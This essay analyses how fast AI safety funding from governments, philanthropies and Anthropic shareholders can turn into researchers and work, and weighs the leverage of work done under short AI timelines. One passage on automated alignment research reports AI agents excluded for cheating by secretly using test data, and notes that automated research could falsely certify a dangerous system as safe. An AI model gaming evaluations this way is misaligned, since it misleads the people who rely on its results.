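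The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends existing funding levels. Congress had passed none of its regular funding bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and the stopgap expires on 11 December. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, described the talks on 20 November as stalled, with a shutdown possible. If Congress passes another stopgap, the centre will probably continue at about $10 million a year.

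Last year's talks also ran late. After the longest shutdown in US history, Congress passed a stopgap that lasted until 30 January 2026, according to FAS's *Gil on the Hill*. The centre could not be sure of its budget until about a third of the way through the fiscal year. Such uncertainty makes it hard to recruit specialists whom AI companies also want.

The president's request is also out of date. IFP points out that officials prepared it before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. By June 2026 the administration was working on its request for 2028, its next regular chance to ask for more money.

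### Directors, publication and the White House

The centre has had more trouble with its leadership than with its budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

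Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved in the centre's work, and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the centre might soften its findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The arrangement might raise projected funding, but outside researchers gain nothing from a larger budget if the centre does not share its results.

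About $5 million of the increase proposed in the budget request is for the centre to research and publish evaluations of advanced models, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Only some of this would count as AI safety work. The same is true of another of the centre's tasks, studying how far Chinese developers have progressed. A careful projection would therefore count only part of the $27 million.

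### The European Union, Canada and Japan

Budgets elsewhere are harder to compare. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, is part of the European Commission, so the cost of the 50 staff McAleese counted there is included in the Commission's costs. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, an average of C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an existing government technology agency, so anyone counting its budget must separate it from the agency's.

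### How last year's projections would have erred

In October 2025, a forecaster who trusted the official plan would have projected £60 million for the UK institute in 2027/28. If the government spreads the new money over three years, the figure will be £100 million, and that projection would be 40% too low. A forecaster who instead applied the growth factor of 1.6 from private donations would have projected £169 million, which would be 69% too high.

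A forecast for the American centre, by contrast, would probably have been too high. In autumn 2025 the administration had just given the centre a long list of new tasks, and a forecaster could reasonably have expected its budget to grow. Even the $26 million that IFP later estimated for a limited version would have been 2.6 times the 2026 appropriation. Repeating the previous year's $10 million would have predicted the appropriation exactly, but not the loss of two directors or the halt in publication.

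These cases suggest a different baseline for each country, though two cases can't establish a rule. British plans are a sensible baseline because they cover several years and already have a minister's approval, and a forecaster can add some chance of an increase after an accident. For the US centre, the last appropriation is a better baseline than any request or authorisation until Congress passes a new funding law.

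The most likely budget may still be far from the average. Suppose, for illustration, that the centre's 2027 budget has a 50% chance of staying at $10 million, a 35% chance of rising to the $27 million in the request, and a 15% chance of reaching the full $84 million. The average, weighted by these chances, is about $27 million, almost three times the most likely budget. A projection for the whole field can use the average, but a nonprofit seeking a 2027 contract from the centre should plan for a budget of $10 million.

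## Working out how fast money can become people and research

A field that adds 40% to its staff every year takes almost seven years to grow tenfold, even if donors provide ten times the money on the first day. At 26% a year, the growth rate between McAleese's separate counts of technical staff, it takes ten years. More money can raise these rates, but only if it speeds up the stage that is holding up the rest. Someone has to find and judge a proposal, and founders often have to set up an organisation before it can hire anyone. The organisation then has to recruit and train staff, and supervise them for months or years. Chuzeville's guess that the field could spend only $0.92 billion well in 2028 combines the limits from all these stages in a single figure.

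### Finding and judging proposals

The staff numbers in Manifund's table of 11 funders add up to about 110 FTEs, including some support staff. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker made a quick estimate in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If those people direct about $1.8 billion in 2026, each handles $30 million to $60 million on average.

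The amount of money each grantmaker has to direct varies a lot between funders. Manifund's figures imply about $27 million per person at Longview Philanthropy and $4 million for the one person making grants at BlueDot Impact. At the OpenAI Foundation, two people would have to direct $125 million each. That is feasible if they make a few very large grants, but not if they want to support hundreds of small projects.

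Coefficient Giving thinks a shortage of grantmakers is holding up its spending. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its recruitment post from May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, the money is usually delayed by another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned to, and it extended the May deadline because too few people had applied.

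Its technical safety team is a test of this claim. The team roughly tripled in a year, to three grant investigators by late 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Staff thought impact per dollar stayed about the same. They were judging their own grants, but if good proposals had been scarce, adding staff should have had much less effect.

A decision on an existing proposal can take days or a couple of months. Lightcone Commons, for example, allowed two months between its August deadline and its recommendations. Coefficient Giving now spends more time on a slower process, in which staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help that person start an organisation. It closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff for this work.

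Funders can also make grants faster by vetting them less thoroughly. A contributor to *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* has the impression that grant investigations are less rigorous than they were a year ago.

New donors may add to existing grantmakers' work. In the Asterisk discussion, Rob Reich said that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money during their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. He suggested that they give through organisations such as Coefficient Giving, which would then have to hire the staff instead.

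### Founding organisations

MATS, the research fellowship that Coefficient Giving has supported since 2019, is one source of founders. According to MATS, it has trained 446 fellows in four years, and around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. That would be about 45 people but fewer organisations, because many founders work in pairs or groups. MATS's autumn 2026 programme added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

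Even after a successful start, MATS needed about six years from its first grant to grow to the point of taking in around 100 fellows twice a year. A new organisation with tens of millions of dollars could grow faster, but it would still need managers, an office and a research plan before it could use dozens of researchers.

### Recruiting

Organisations receive many applications and still struggle to fill posts. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. It reports that one job received 670 applications, while other posts stayed open for months. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a role managing a small team.

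Some of this delay comes from poorly designed hiring, such as asking for familiarity with the AI safety community instead of the skills the job needs. But employers also have trouble telling from an application who will do well. MATS (2026) found that application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who would be admitted but not how well they would do.

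This is why employers rely so heavily on recommendations from people who have worked with the candidate. Such recommendations are hard to scale because each researcher can vouch for only so many people, and outsiders may not know any of the researchers whose opinions employers trust.

### Training programmes

ARENA, a London course that teaches machine learning skills for safety work, lasts five weeks. MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks and pairs each fellow with a researcher.

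| | MATS | ARENA |
|---|---|---|
| Recent intake | About 200 a year in 2025; about 120 offers for summer 2026 | 83 people in three courses, September 2025 to June 2026 |
| Applications | About 2,200 for summer 2026 | About 370 for January 2026, 571 for summer 2026 |
| Cost per person | $40,800 for each additional fellow | Perhaps £10,000 to £15,000 |
| Reported outcome | About 80% of alumni work on AI safety | 6 of 26 had a confirmed full-time safety job at the end of the summer course |

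The cost figure for MATS is MATS's own estimate. The figure for ARENA is a rough calculation from Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which records a 2025 grant of £817,200. The calculation assumes that the grant paid for two or three courses and that ARENA had no other income.

At these prices, applicants would run out long before money. An extra $100 million would pay for about 2,450 additional MATS fellows, which is more than the number of people who applied for summer 2026.

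The number of applicants has also grown much faster than the number of researchers. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, or 2.7-fold a year. Ryan Kidd of MATS writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the research talent MATS places in the field is growing only 1.25-fold a year, which would double it in three years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. A projection based on applications would therefore greatly exaggerate the workforce's growth.

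The share of graduates with safety jobs can also exaggerate what a course achieved. ARENA reports that all six people with confirmed jobs had secured them before the course started. Another six were in hiring processes at the end, and two of those processes came directly from being at ARENA. Most of the rest were applying or planned to. Some will have found jobs since, but the course had probably added few people to the workforce by the time it ended.

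For MATS, the 80% includes people who would have entered the field anyway, and nobody knows how many there were. Its alumni survey can't be used to estimate that number, because mostly engaged and successful alumni answered. The MATS analysis of that survey also implausibly shows 94% of respondents from one recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so it doesn't show how many alumni the companies hire.

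### Supervising new researchers

A short course rarely makes someone an independent researcher. MATS fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied for it in recent cohorts were accepted, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Someone who applied in June 2026 for the autumn programme would finish the main part in December and the extension between about June and December 2027, 12 to 18 months after applying.

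It also takes up a lot of senior researchers' time. MATS has about 100 mentors for roughly 120 fellows in each cohort. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major obstacle for technical organisations. These organisations therefore hired only people who needed very little supervision. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that employers most wanted people who could lead work independently.

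The need for supervision can limit how fast the field grows. If each independent researcher trains one newcomer to work independently every two years, the number of independent researchers doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year. If the training takes three years, growth falls to 26% a year. Experienced people arriving from other fields would raise these rates, and departures would lower them.

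### An organisation with five times its budget

Suppose an organisation has 30 staff and a budget of $9 million a year, or $300,000 per person. It can grow its staff by 40% a year without lowering its standards. A donor then raises its budget to $45 million.

The table assumes that each year's new staff start on the first day of the year. The organisation also spends $60,000 more per person on pay and $100,000 more per person on computing.

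| Year | Staff | Staff at the old cost | Higher pay | Extra computing | Added to reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | $12.6m | $2.5m | $4.2m | $25.7m |
| 2 | 59 | $17.7m | $3.5m | $5.9m | $17.9m |
| 3 | 82 | $24.6m | $4.9m | $8.2m | $7.3m |

In the first year the organisation has five times the money but only 1.4 times the staff. By the third year it has 2.7 times the staff and about $51 million in reserves, more than a third of everything it received. The reserves would help if the donor stopped giving, but the organisation hasn't yet spent them on research.

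Each person now costs $460,000 a year instead of $300,000, so the organisation's $45 million annual budget supports 98 people, which is 3.3 times the original number rather than five times. Dividing the new budget by the old cost per person would wrongly project 150 people. The higher pay may still be worthwhile if it keeps experienced staff from leaving, and the computing may make each researcher more productive.

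One organisation may be able to grow by 40% by hiring from the others. But if every organisation gets five times its budget at once, they will bid against each other for the same senior researchers, and more of the money will go to higher salaries.

### Competition from AI companies

AI companies compete to hire the same people, and they can offer very high pay and access to the most advanced models. Kidd says the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Some commenters on his post think most of the best safety researchers already work at these companies.

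When a company hires a safety researcher from a nonprofit, the field's headcount may not change, but the number of independent researchers falls. Headcount does fall when someone leaves safety work to make AI more capable. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* helped recruit for a safety organisation between 2018 and 2020. The clearest effect they recall is that someone who had seemed uninterested in AI safety decided to pursue it, then joined OpenAI a few months later to work on capabilities.

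Donors can respond by funding higher nonprofit salaries, but the companies can probably raise their offers too. Higher salaries will probably be more effective at recruiting people who already prefer independent work but can't afford the pay cut.

### Is the shortage of supervisors, founders, grantmakers or money?

People in the field disagree about which shortage matters most, and they tend to name the one closest to their own work. Kidd, who runs a programme that trains researchers and future founders, thinks founders and training programmes are the main limit, and acknowledges his conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving emphasised the shortage of grantmakers in a job advertisement. *We need unhobbled donors*, an appeal to donors, says capital isn't flowing fast enough into quick grants.

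Kidd argues that a good founder creates jobs for many people, whereas a single hire adds only one. He wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, which requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. Even the lower rate is faster than the 25% growth he reports for the talent that MATS places.

His critics reply that large organisations can already absorb many more people, and that founding an organisation is very hard without experience in the field. A safety nonprofit may keep its funding for years despite a bad research plan, whereas a company with a bad product loses customers. Some critics also think growth has already lowered the quality of MATS fellows, while Kidd believes their technical ability has risen. Later MATS data don't clearly support either view, since average ratings from mentors stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. However, different mentors rated each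 cohort, and the critics worry more about fellows' understanding of AI risk than about their technical skill.

A shortage of grantmakers contributes to the shortage of founders. A footnote in another copy of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that grantmakers can find more founders by spending more time looking, and that Coefficient Giving has had much of its success with people outside its usual networks.

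The writer Scott Alexander questioned whether grantmakers are the limit on how fast money can be put to use. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions of dollars to such groups after temporary grantmakers have spent a month or two on the task. He asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same if that works.

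A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that an organisation might be seeking other donors to avoid depending on one, or might have good uses for the money that still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. Others were waiting for an investigation that staff had no time to do. Only this last reason reflects a shortage of grantmakers. The reply therefore partly supports Alexander's point, since a donor with a slightly lower standard could fund some of these organisations immediately.

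The main limit on growth probably depends on the kind of work. An established technical group with plenty of money needs senior researchers, while a problem that no organisation works on needs a founder and someone to find that founder. Money is more often the limit for political advocacy, which many charitable funders can't support, and for small projects that need a decision within days. The limit can also move from the grantmaker to the organisation it funds. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution took little grantmaker time per dollar, but Resolution now has to find the researchers.

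### Could donors buy AI labour instead?

If people are scarce, donors could pay for computing power and have AI systems do the research. The LessWrong author who put 2026 donations at $1.6 billion thinks this could absorb tens of billions of today's dollars during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. The money would pay mainly for AI labour and experiments. The author would probably spend most AI safety philanthropy this way if they controlled all of it.

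The author still thinks today's nonprofits are a better use of the next dollar. The author estimates that giving them another $1 million does as much good as lowering the chance of an AI takeover by 1.5 in a million, compared with about 0.4 in a million for computing power, or perhaps 1 with better investment beforehand. Computing power is attractive because it might absorb far more money before further spending does less good. The author calls these figures very unstable and isn't sure that donors will be able to buy the computing power or use it well.

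AI systems can already do some safety research cheaply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested agents on training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training method closed. Two human researchers reached 23% in seven days. Agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then reached 97% in five more days. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

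*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second experiment, which covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. Teams of five AI agents proposed training methods to reduce them, tested the methods on small models and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on each of the seven problems the humans worked on. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

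The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, so the comparison favours the agents. But the methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

At $22 an hour, $1 billion would buy about 45 million hours of agent work, about as many as 23,000 people work in a year. That workforce would be about 20 times the size of the whole field by McAleese's count, but the agents can't yet replace 23,000 researchers. In both experiments, people had chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied the creation of new benchmarks, where nobody supplies a scoring method in advance, and found that humans still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas.

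The human share of the work then limits output. If agents do a fraction p of a project and people must do the rest, unlimited computing power can multiply each person's output by at most 1/(1 − p), which is fivefold when p is 80% and twentyfold when it is 95%. Hiring managers told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because juniors often accept poor code without noticing. Cheap AI labour may therefore make senior people even scarcer in the short run.

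Checking results is likely to be the hardest part of research to automate. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded 2.4% for cheating, such as secretly using test data. Cheating and honest mistakes are harder to spot when there is no fixed score to check against. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

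Donors also depend on companies to sell them computing power. Some people on LessWrong expect that during an intelligence explosion, AI companies would use more computing power for their own research than they sell to the public. Others reply that several companies have plenty, and donors need only one of them to sell. Both groups could be right, but a shortage would probably raise the price just when donors planned to buy.

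Saving the money until then carries another risk. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that donors can't easily jump from giving small amounts to giving huge ones, because learning to give takes time. This also applies to spending on computing power. A donor who hopes to spend $10 billion that way in 2029 needs people to start working out well before then which problems to give the agents and how to check their answers.

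## Testing a projection against an early arrival of transformative AI

A projection for 2031 assumes that transformative AI won't arrive before then. If it arrives in 2028, the researchers the field would have hired in 2029 and 2030 will come too late, however accurate the projection. So the calculation needs an arrival date as well as a growth factor.

Suppose the field does one unit of work this year, g units next year, g² the year after, and so on for the T years left before transformative AI arrives. The total is (gᵀ − 1)/(g − 1), so this year's work makes up the following share of all the work done in time:

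(g − 1)/(gᵀ − 1)

If the field doesn't grow at all, the share is simply 1/T.

| Growth factor | Where it comes from | 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left | Two-year share ÷ ten-year share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No growth | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5 |
| 1.17 | All staff, McAleese's 2025 lists | 46% | 14% | 4.5% | 10 |
| 1.26 | Technical staff, his separate counts | 44% | 12% | 2.9% | 15 |
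| 1.6 | Donations, LessWrong post | 38% | 6% | 0.6% | 70 |

Almost all the variation between rows is in the ten-year column, because two years is too short for growth to matter much. If donations are a good guide to the amount of work, this year's share of the work is about 70 times as large in the two-year case as in the ten-year case. If the amount of work stops growing, the share is only 5 times as large.

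### How much the leverage argument depends on growth

The ratios in the last column of the table also give the value of an extra unit of work this year in the two-year case relative to the ten-year case, under a rule about diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt (2015) applies to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. When people's guesses about how hard a problem is span several factors of ten, he expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Each doubling of the total then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total.

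Someone who thinks arrival in ten years is 20 times as likely as arrival in two should still aim at the two-year case if g = 1.6, because it is 70/20, or 3.5, times as valuable to work on. With no growth, the ten-year case is four times as valuable. The leverage argument therefore depends on the growth projection, and a donor who dismisses the new AI fortunes as unreliable can't consistently cite the factor of 70.

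Even a small chance that growth fails weakens the argument a lot. Cotton-Barratt points out that one should average 1/x rather than x, which gives extra weight to futures where the field stays small. If there is a 10% chance of no growth and a 90% chance of g = 1.6, this year's expected share in the ten-year case rises from 0.6% to 1.5%, and the ratio drops from 70 to about 26. If the two chances are equal, the ratio drops to about 8.

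Past work also lowers the ratio, to the extent that it is still useful. If the field has always grown by a factor of 1.6 and all its past work is still useful, adding that work to both totals reduces the ratio from 70 to 43. The ratio falls further if returns diminish more slowly. *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario*, a discussion of the leverage argument's strength, notes that the argument fails if returns don't diminish at all. In an intermediate case, where the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the square root of the total, the factor of 70 would become about 8.

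Cotton-Barratt's own numbers depend just as heavily on growth. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the late problem would receive 10 times the resources. Multiplying these makes work on the early problem about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late one. But the five estimates of the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30. With the other two numbers unchanged, the result ranges from about 0.5 to 10, so the lowest estimate of growth would make work on the late problem more valuable.

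He also built a second model, in which present work attracts future work. Someone who makes the field 1% larger today makes it 1% larger permanently, so the benefit doesn't shrink as the field grows. In that model, work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable. He thinks the truth is between the two models. The leverage argument is therefore much stronger for someone writing a paper about current models than for someone training researchers who will train others.

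People who apply the argument in practice use much smaller factors than 70. The newsletter Multiplier gives work that matters before 2029 three times the weight of work that matters from 2029 to 2036, and nine times the weight of work that matters later. The weights come from a 2024 survey inside Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and the newsletter's author admits they could be totally wrong. If the field's growth alone explained the ninefold difference, comparing two years left with ten, the field would be growing about 14% a year, far below the 60% that the LessWrong post reports for donations.

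Some decisions don't depend much on the exact factor. Multiplier gives the example of a two-year master's degree, finished at the end of 2028, that would make someone 40% more effective until 2036. It assigns 15% of the importance of all AI decisions to the years before 2029 and 45% to the years from 2029 to 2036. Without leverage weights, the degree is worthwhile, because it gains 18 points (40% of 45) and gives up 15. But it isn't worthwhile if the early years get a weight above 1.2. Work done now would exceed that weight even if the field never grew, since one year is half of two years' work but only a sixth of six years' work.

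Regardless of the field's size, preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Two Forethought researchers estimated that this future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027. They expect that more time to prepare would lower the risk of a few people seizing power. They concede that they could have ranked 2027 above 2035 if they had made the estimates on another day. A factor of 1.5 would noticeably reduce a factor of 5, but it matters little beside a factor of 70.

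### How far forecasts of the date differ

The growth factor matters more because people disagree about T by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 2047.

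Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose estimates Multiplier uses, gives roughly a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different milestones, and AI could automate its own development well before it could do every office job cheaply. But that probably doesn't explain the whole difference of almost 20 years.

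Forecasters also revise their timelines. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), almost everyone it tracks moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. *Q2 5 2026 timelines update uplift and revenue* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model team, which produces a quantitative forecast, also shortened its timelines slightly.

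A growth factor measured over a few years can't be extended to the later dates. If donations grew by 60% a year until 2049, they would reach about $80 trillion a year. If the field instead grows by 60% a year for five years and then stays the same size, this year's work is about 1.5% of the total in the ten-year case, which is 1/26 of its share in the two-year case. For anyone who expects transformative AI around 2050, the size at which the field levels off matters much more than this year's growth rate.

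### When each source of growth would turn into work

The formula assumes that growth starts at once, but donors first have to give the new money and charities have to hire people with it. One LessWrong author guessed in spring 2026 that Anthropic's staff would start giving on a large scale three to nine months after a listing. The lock-up makes the later end of that range more realistic. If an employee donates shares in mid-May 2027 and everything goes smoothly, a charity might have the money in September. If it then takes eight months to recruit someone experienced, that person starts in May 2028. That leaves eight months of work before the end of 2028, or 44 months before the end of 2031.

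Borrowing against the shares could have shortened this delay, but the same author says employees' contracts ruled out such loans before the listing. The author also considered informal trades, in which a donor with cash now funds what an Anthropic employee recommends and the employee returns the favour later. These trades are hard to enforce, and the author thought them very risky between people whose aims only partly match.

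| Source | First new money | In use by end of 2027 | In use by end of 2028 | In use by end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants | Already flowing | New staff and computing at existing organisations | The same, with two-year grants up for renewal | Depends on renewals |
| OpenAI Foundation | Already flowing, though little is known to be for safety | Staff hired with the earliest grants | Newer organisations, if it funds them | Possibly a large programme |
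| Anthropic employees and company match | About September 2027 | Higher pay, computing and reserves; few new staff | Experienced recruits | Newcomers trained since 2028 |
| Anthropic's founders | About May 2027 for up to 29% of their shares; about November 2027 for the rest | Probably almost nothing, unless they give from cash | First large grants, at best | Anything from very little to billions a year |
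| UK AI Security Institute | Probably April 2027 | Computing, contracts and first recruits | Most posts filled | Depends on the plan after March 2030 |
| US centre | Early 2027 if Congress funds the increase; otherwise the 2028 budget | Few or no new staff | Recruits from either budget | Depends on yearly appropriations |
| AI companies' monitoring | Already running | Grows with the activity it covers | The same | The same, unless companies change their rules |

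The entries for the British and American governments assume that recruitment takes most of a year after the money arrives. The founders' entry for 2031 covers such a wide range because they have no binding schedule.

In Chuzeville's base case, most of the new money for AI safety would come too late if transformative AI arrived by the end of 2028. Of the total for 2027 to 2031, only 1.5% would have arrived by the end of 2027 and about 26% by the end of 2028. Gifts from Anthropic's employees could bring some of it sooner, but the model counts money when it becomes available to donors, before anyone has made a grant or hired a researcher.

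Training adds a longer delay. Suppose the field grew by 17% to 40% a year from McAleese's count of 1,100 people in autumn 2025, that all recruits were newcomers who needed two years before they could work independently, and that nobody left:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the field | 1,600 to 2,300 | 1,800 to 3,300 | 2,900 to 9,000 |
| People with at least two years in it | 1,100 to 1,200 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 2,100 to 4,600 |

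If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, the field has already hired nearly all the experienced people it will have by then. Fast growth would give it only about 5% more experienced people than slow growth by that date, but more than twice as many by 2031. Recruiting experienced engineers and officials from elsewhere would help sooner, though they too need some time to learn the subject. People leaving the field would lower all these numbers, and supervising many newcomers would leave experienced staff less time for their own research.

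Adding a delay to the formula makes present work more important in every case. If the amount of work stays flat for two years and then grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, this year's share rises from 38% to 50% in the two-year case and from 0.6% to 0.9% in the ten-year case. The ratio between the two shares falls from 70 to 57, so a delay alone weakens the leverage argument only slightly, far less than a growth rate that never recovered would.

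A planner with a two-year horizon should look for changes that need few new people. An AI company can move engineers to safety work within weeks. Nonprofits can pay to keep experienced researchers or give them more computing power. AI agents can take on more of the research, although there are still too few people to check their results.

### How funding moves with timelines

The growth factor and the arrival date are probably not independent, though the calculation so far has treated them as if they were. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan in its prospectus is to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to fall behind its rivals if this fails. Investors who accept the plan are betting partly on fast progress. If they are right, donors who hold Anthropic shares will be richest when the field has the least time to spend their money.

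Public alarm could follow the same pattern. The British government raised its AI Security Institute's budget after a run of security incidents, and faster AI progress would probably cause more such incidents. But public money also arrives late. Forethought expects no major US government investment in AI safety research if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027.

The companies' own safeguards can grow much sooner, because spending on monitoring rises with the activity being monitored. If AI progress is very fast, company spending would probably be an unusually large share of AI safety work, while outside organisations would be rich on paper but not much bigger.

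A crash in share prices could have the opposite effect, cutting funding and lengthening timelines. thezvi reports that Anthropic had roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power and $131 billion on hand before its listing. The company raised another $107 billion in November, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), an NPR report. Most of the money for its commitments still has to come from future revenue or investors. If investors lost interest, AI companies would probably buy fewer chips and train their next models later. The fall in share prices would also leave safety donors with less to give.

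This pattern would weaken the leverage argument more than anything else in this section. Suppose the field grows by a factor of 1.6 if transformative AI is two years away, but doesn't grow at all if it is ten years away. This year's work then makes up 38% of the total in the first case and 10% in the second, a ratio of less than 4. The leverage argument depends on the field being crowded if timelines are long, but a crash might leave the field no larger than it is today.

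Ten years without growth is an extreme assumption, though. Even at a tenth of the listing price, the Anthropic shares promised to charity could pay out over $1 billion a year for all causes. A slump of two or three years followed by slower growth seems more likely, and would leave a ratio between 4 and 70.

Share prices can also fall for reasons that give little evidence of when transformative AI will arrive. An analyst quoted by KBBI attributed the autumn sell-off to worries about an AI bubble, the financing of AI and returns on investment. The day after Anthropic's listing, Gulf News reported fears of insider selling and a slump across Asian markets. A model could improve quickly while its maker's shareholders lose money, for example because competition lowers prices. The field would then have little time and little money, which is the worst combination for it.

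A simple way to test a projection is to run it three times: once with fast progress and high share prices, once with slow progress and a crash, and once with fast progress and a crash. Each run needs its own growth factor and arrival date, because averaging each of these separately across the runs would hide the connection between them.

### Ord's case for doing different work at different times

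In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. One reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Early researchers may therefore study the wrong risk, use the wrong approach or solve something that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

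Ord gave four reasons to work early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if they are developed early. Money and movements can grow, and he thought an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't speed it up much. He was least sure of this last reason because he didn't know how many years such research needs.

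He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, learning and growing, and leave most of the direct research for later. That advice depended on a forecast of 25 to 35 years until roughly human-level AI. Twelve years have passed since then, and many forecasters now expect it sooner. If only two years are left, a newly recruited student has little time to contribute, and nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait because researchers can already study the models that may matter. Cotton-Barratt's objection that AI might arrive early, and that only people already in the field could prepare for it, applied even in 2014.

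Ord still defends slow projects, but he now argues from uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after considering them.

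The 80% accounts only for the chance of being too late. Ord acknowledges that work done now is also worth more because the field is small, and that this sometimes matters more. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but argued for a balanced portfolio. Supporters of short-timeline work reply that it usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at the 2040s rarely helps if AI arrives in 2028. Ord worries that the safety community is already betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. If that date passes without transformative AI, he thinks people may stop listening to the community's warnings.

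### Kaufman's case for giving before the new donors

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works on the early detection of pandemics, made a simpler argument for giving sooner. He said that Anthropic's staff might soon give billions and that organisations can't grow fast enough to use it all well, so each dollar given before then should do more good. He normally gives half his income and was considering giving some of his savings too.

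In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. Giving the second $100,000 this year instead raises this year's budget by 9%, while keeping it for next year raises next year's by 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, the early gift does almost nine times as much good. It can also help the charity hire managers and plan, so it can use the larger sums later.

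He was partly right. By Manifund's figures, funding roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, rather than rising tenfold, and most of the increase came before Anthropic's staff could give much. A dollar given in 2025 was therefore about three times as large a share of that year's funding as a dollar given in 2026.

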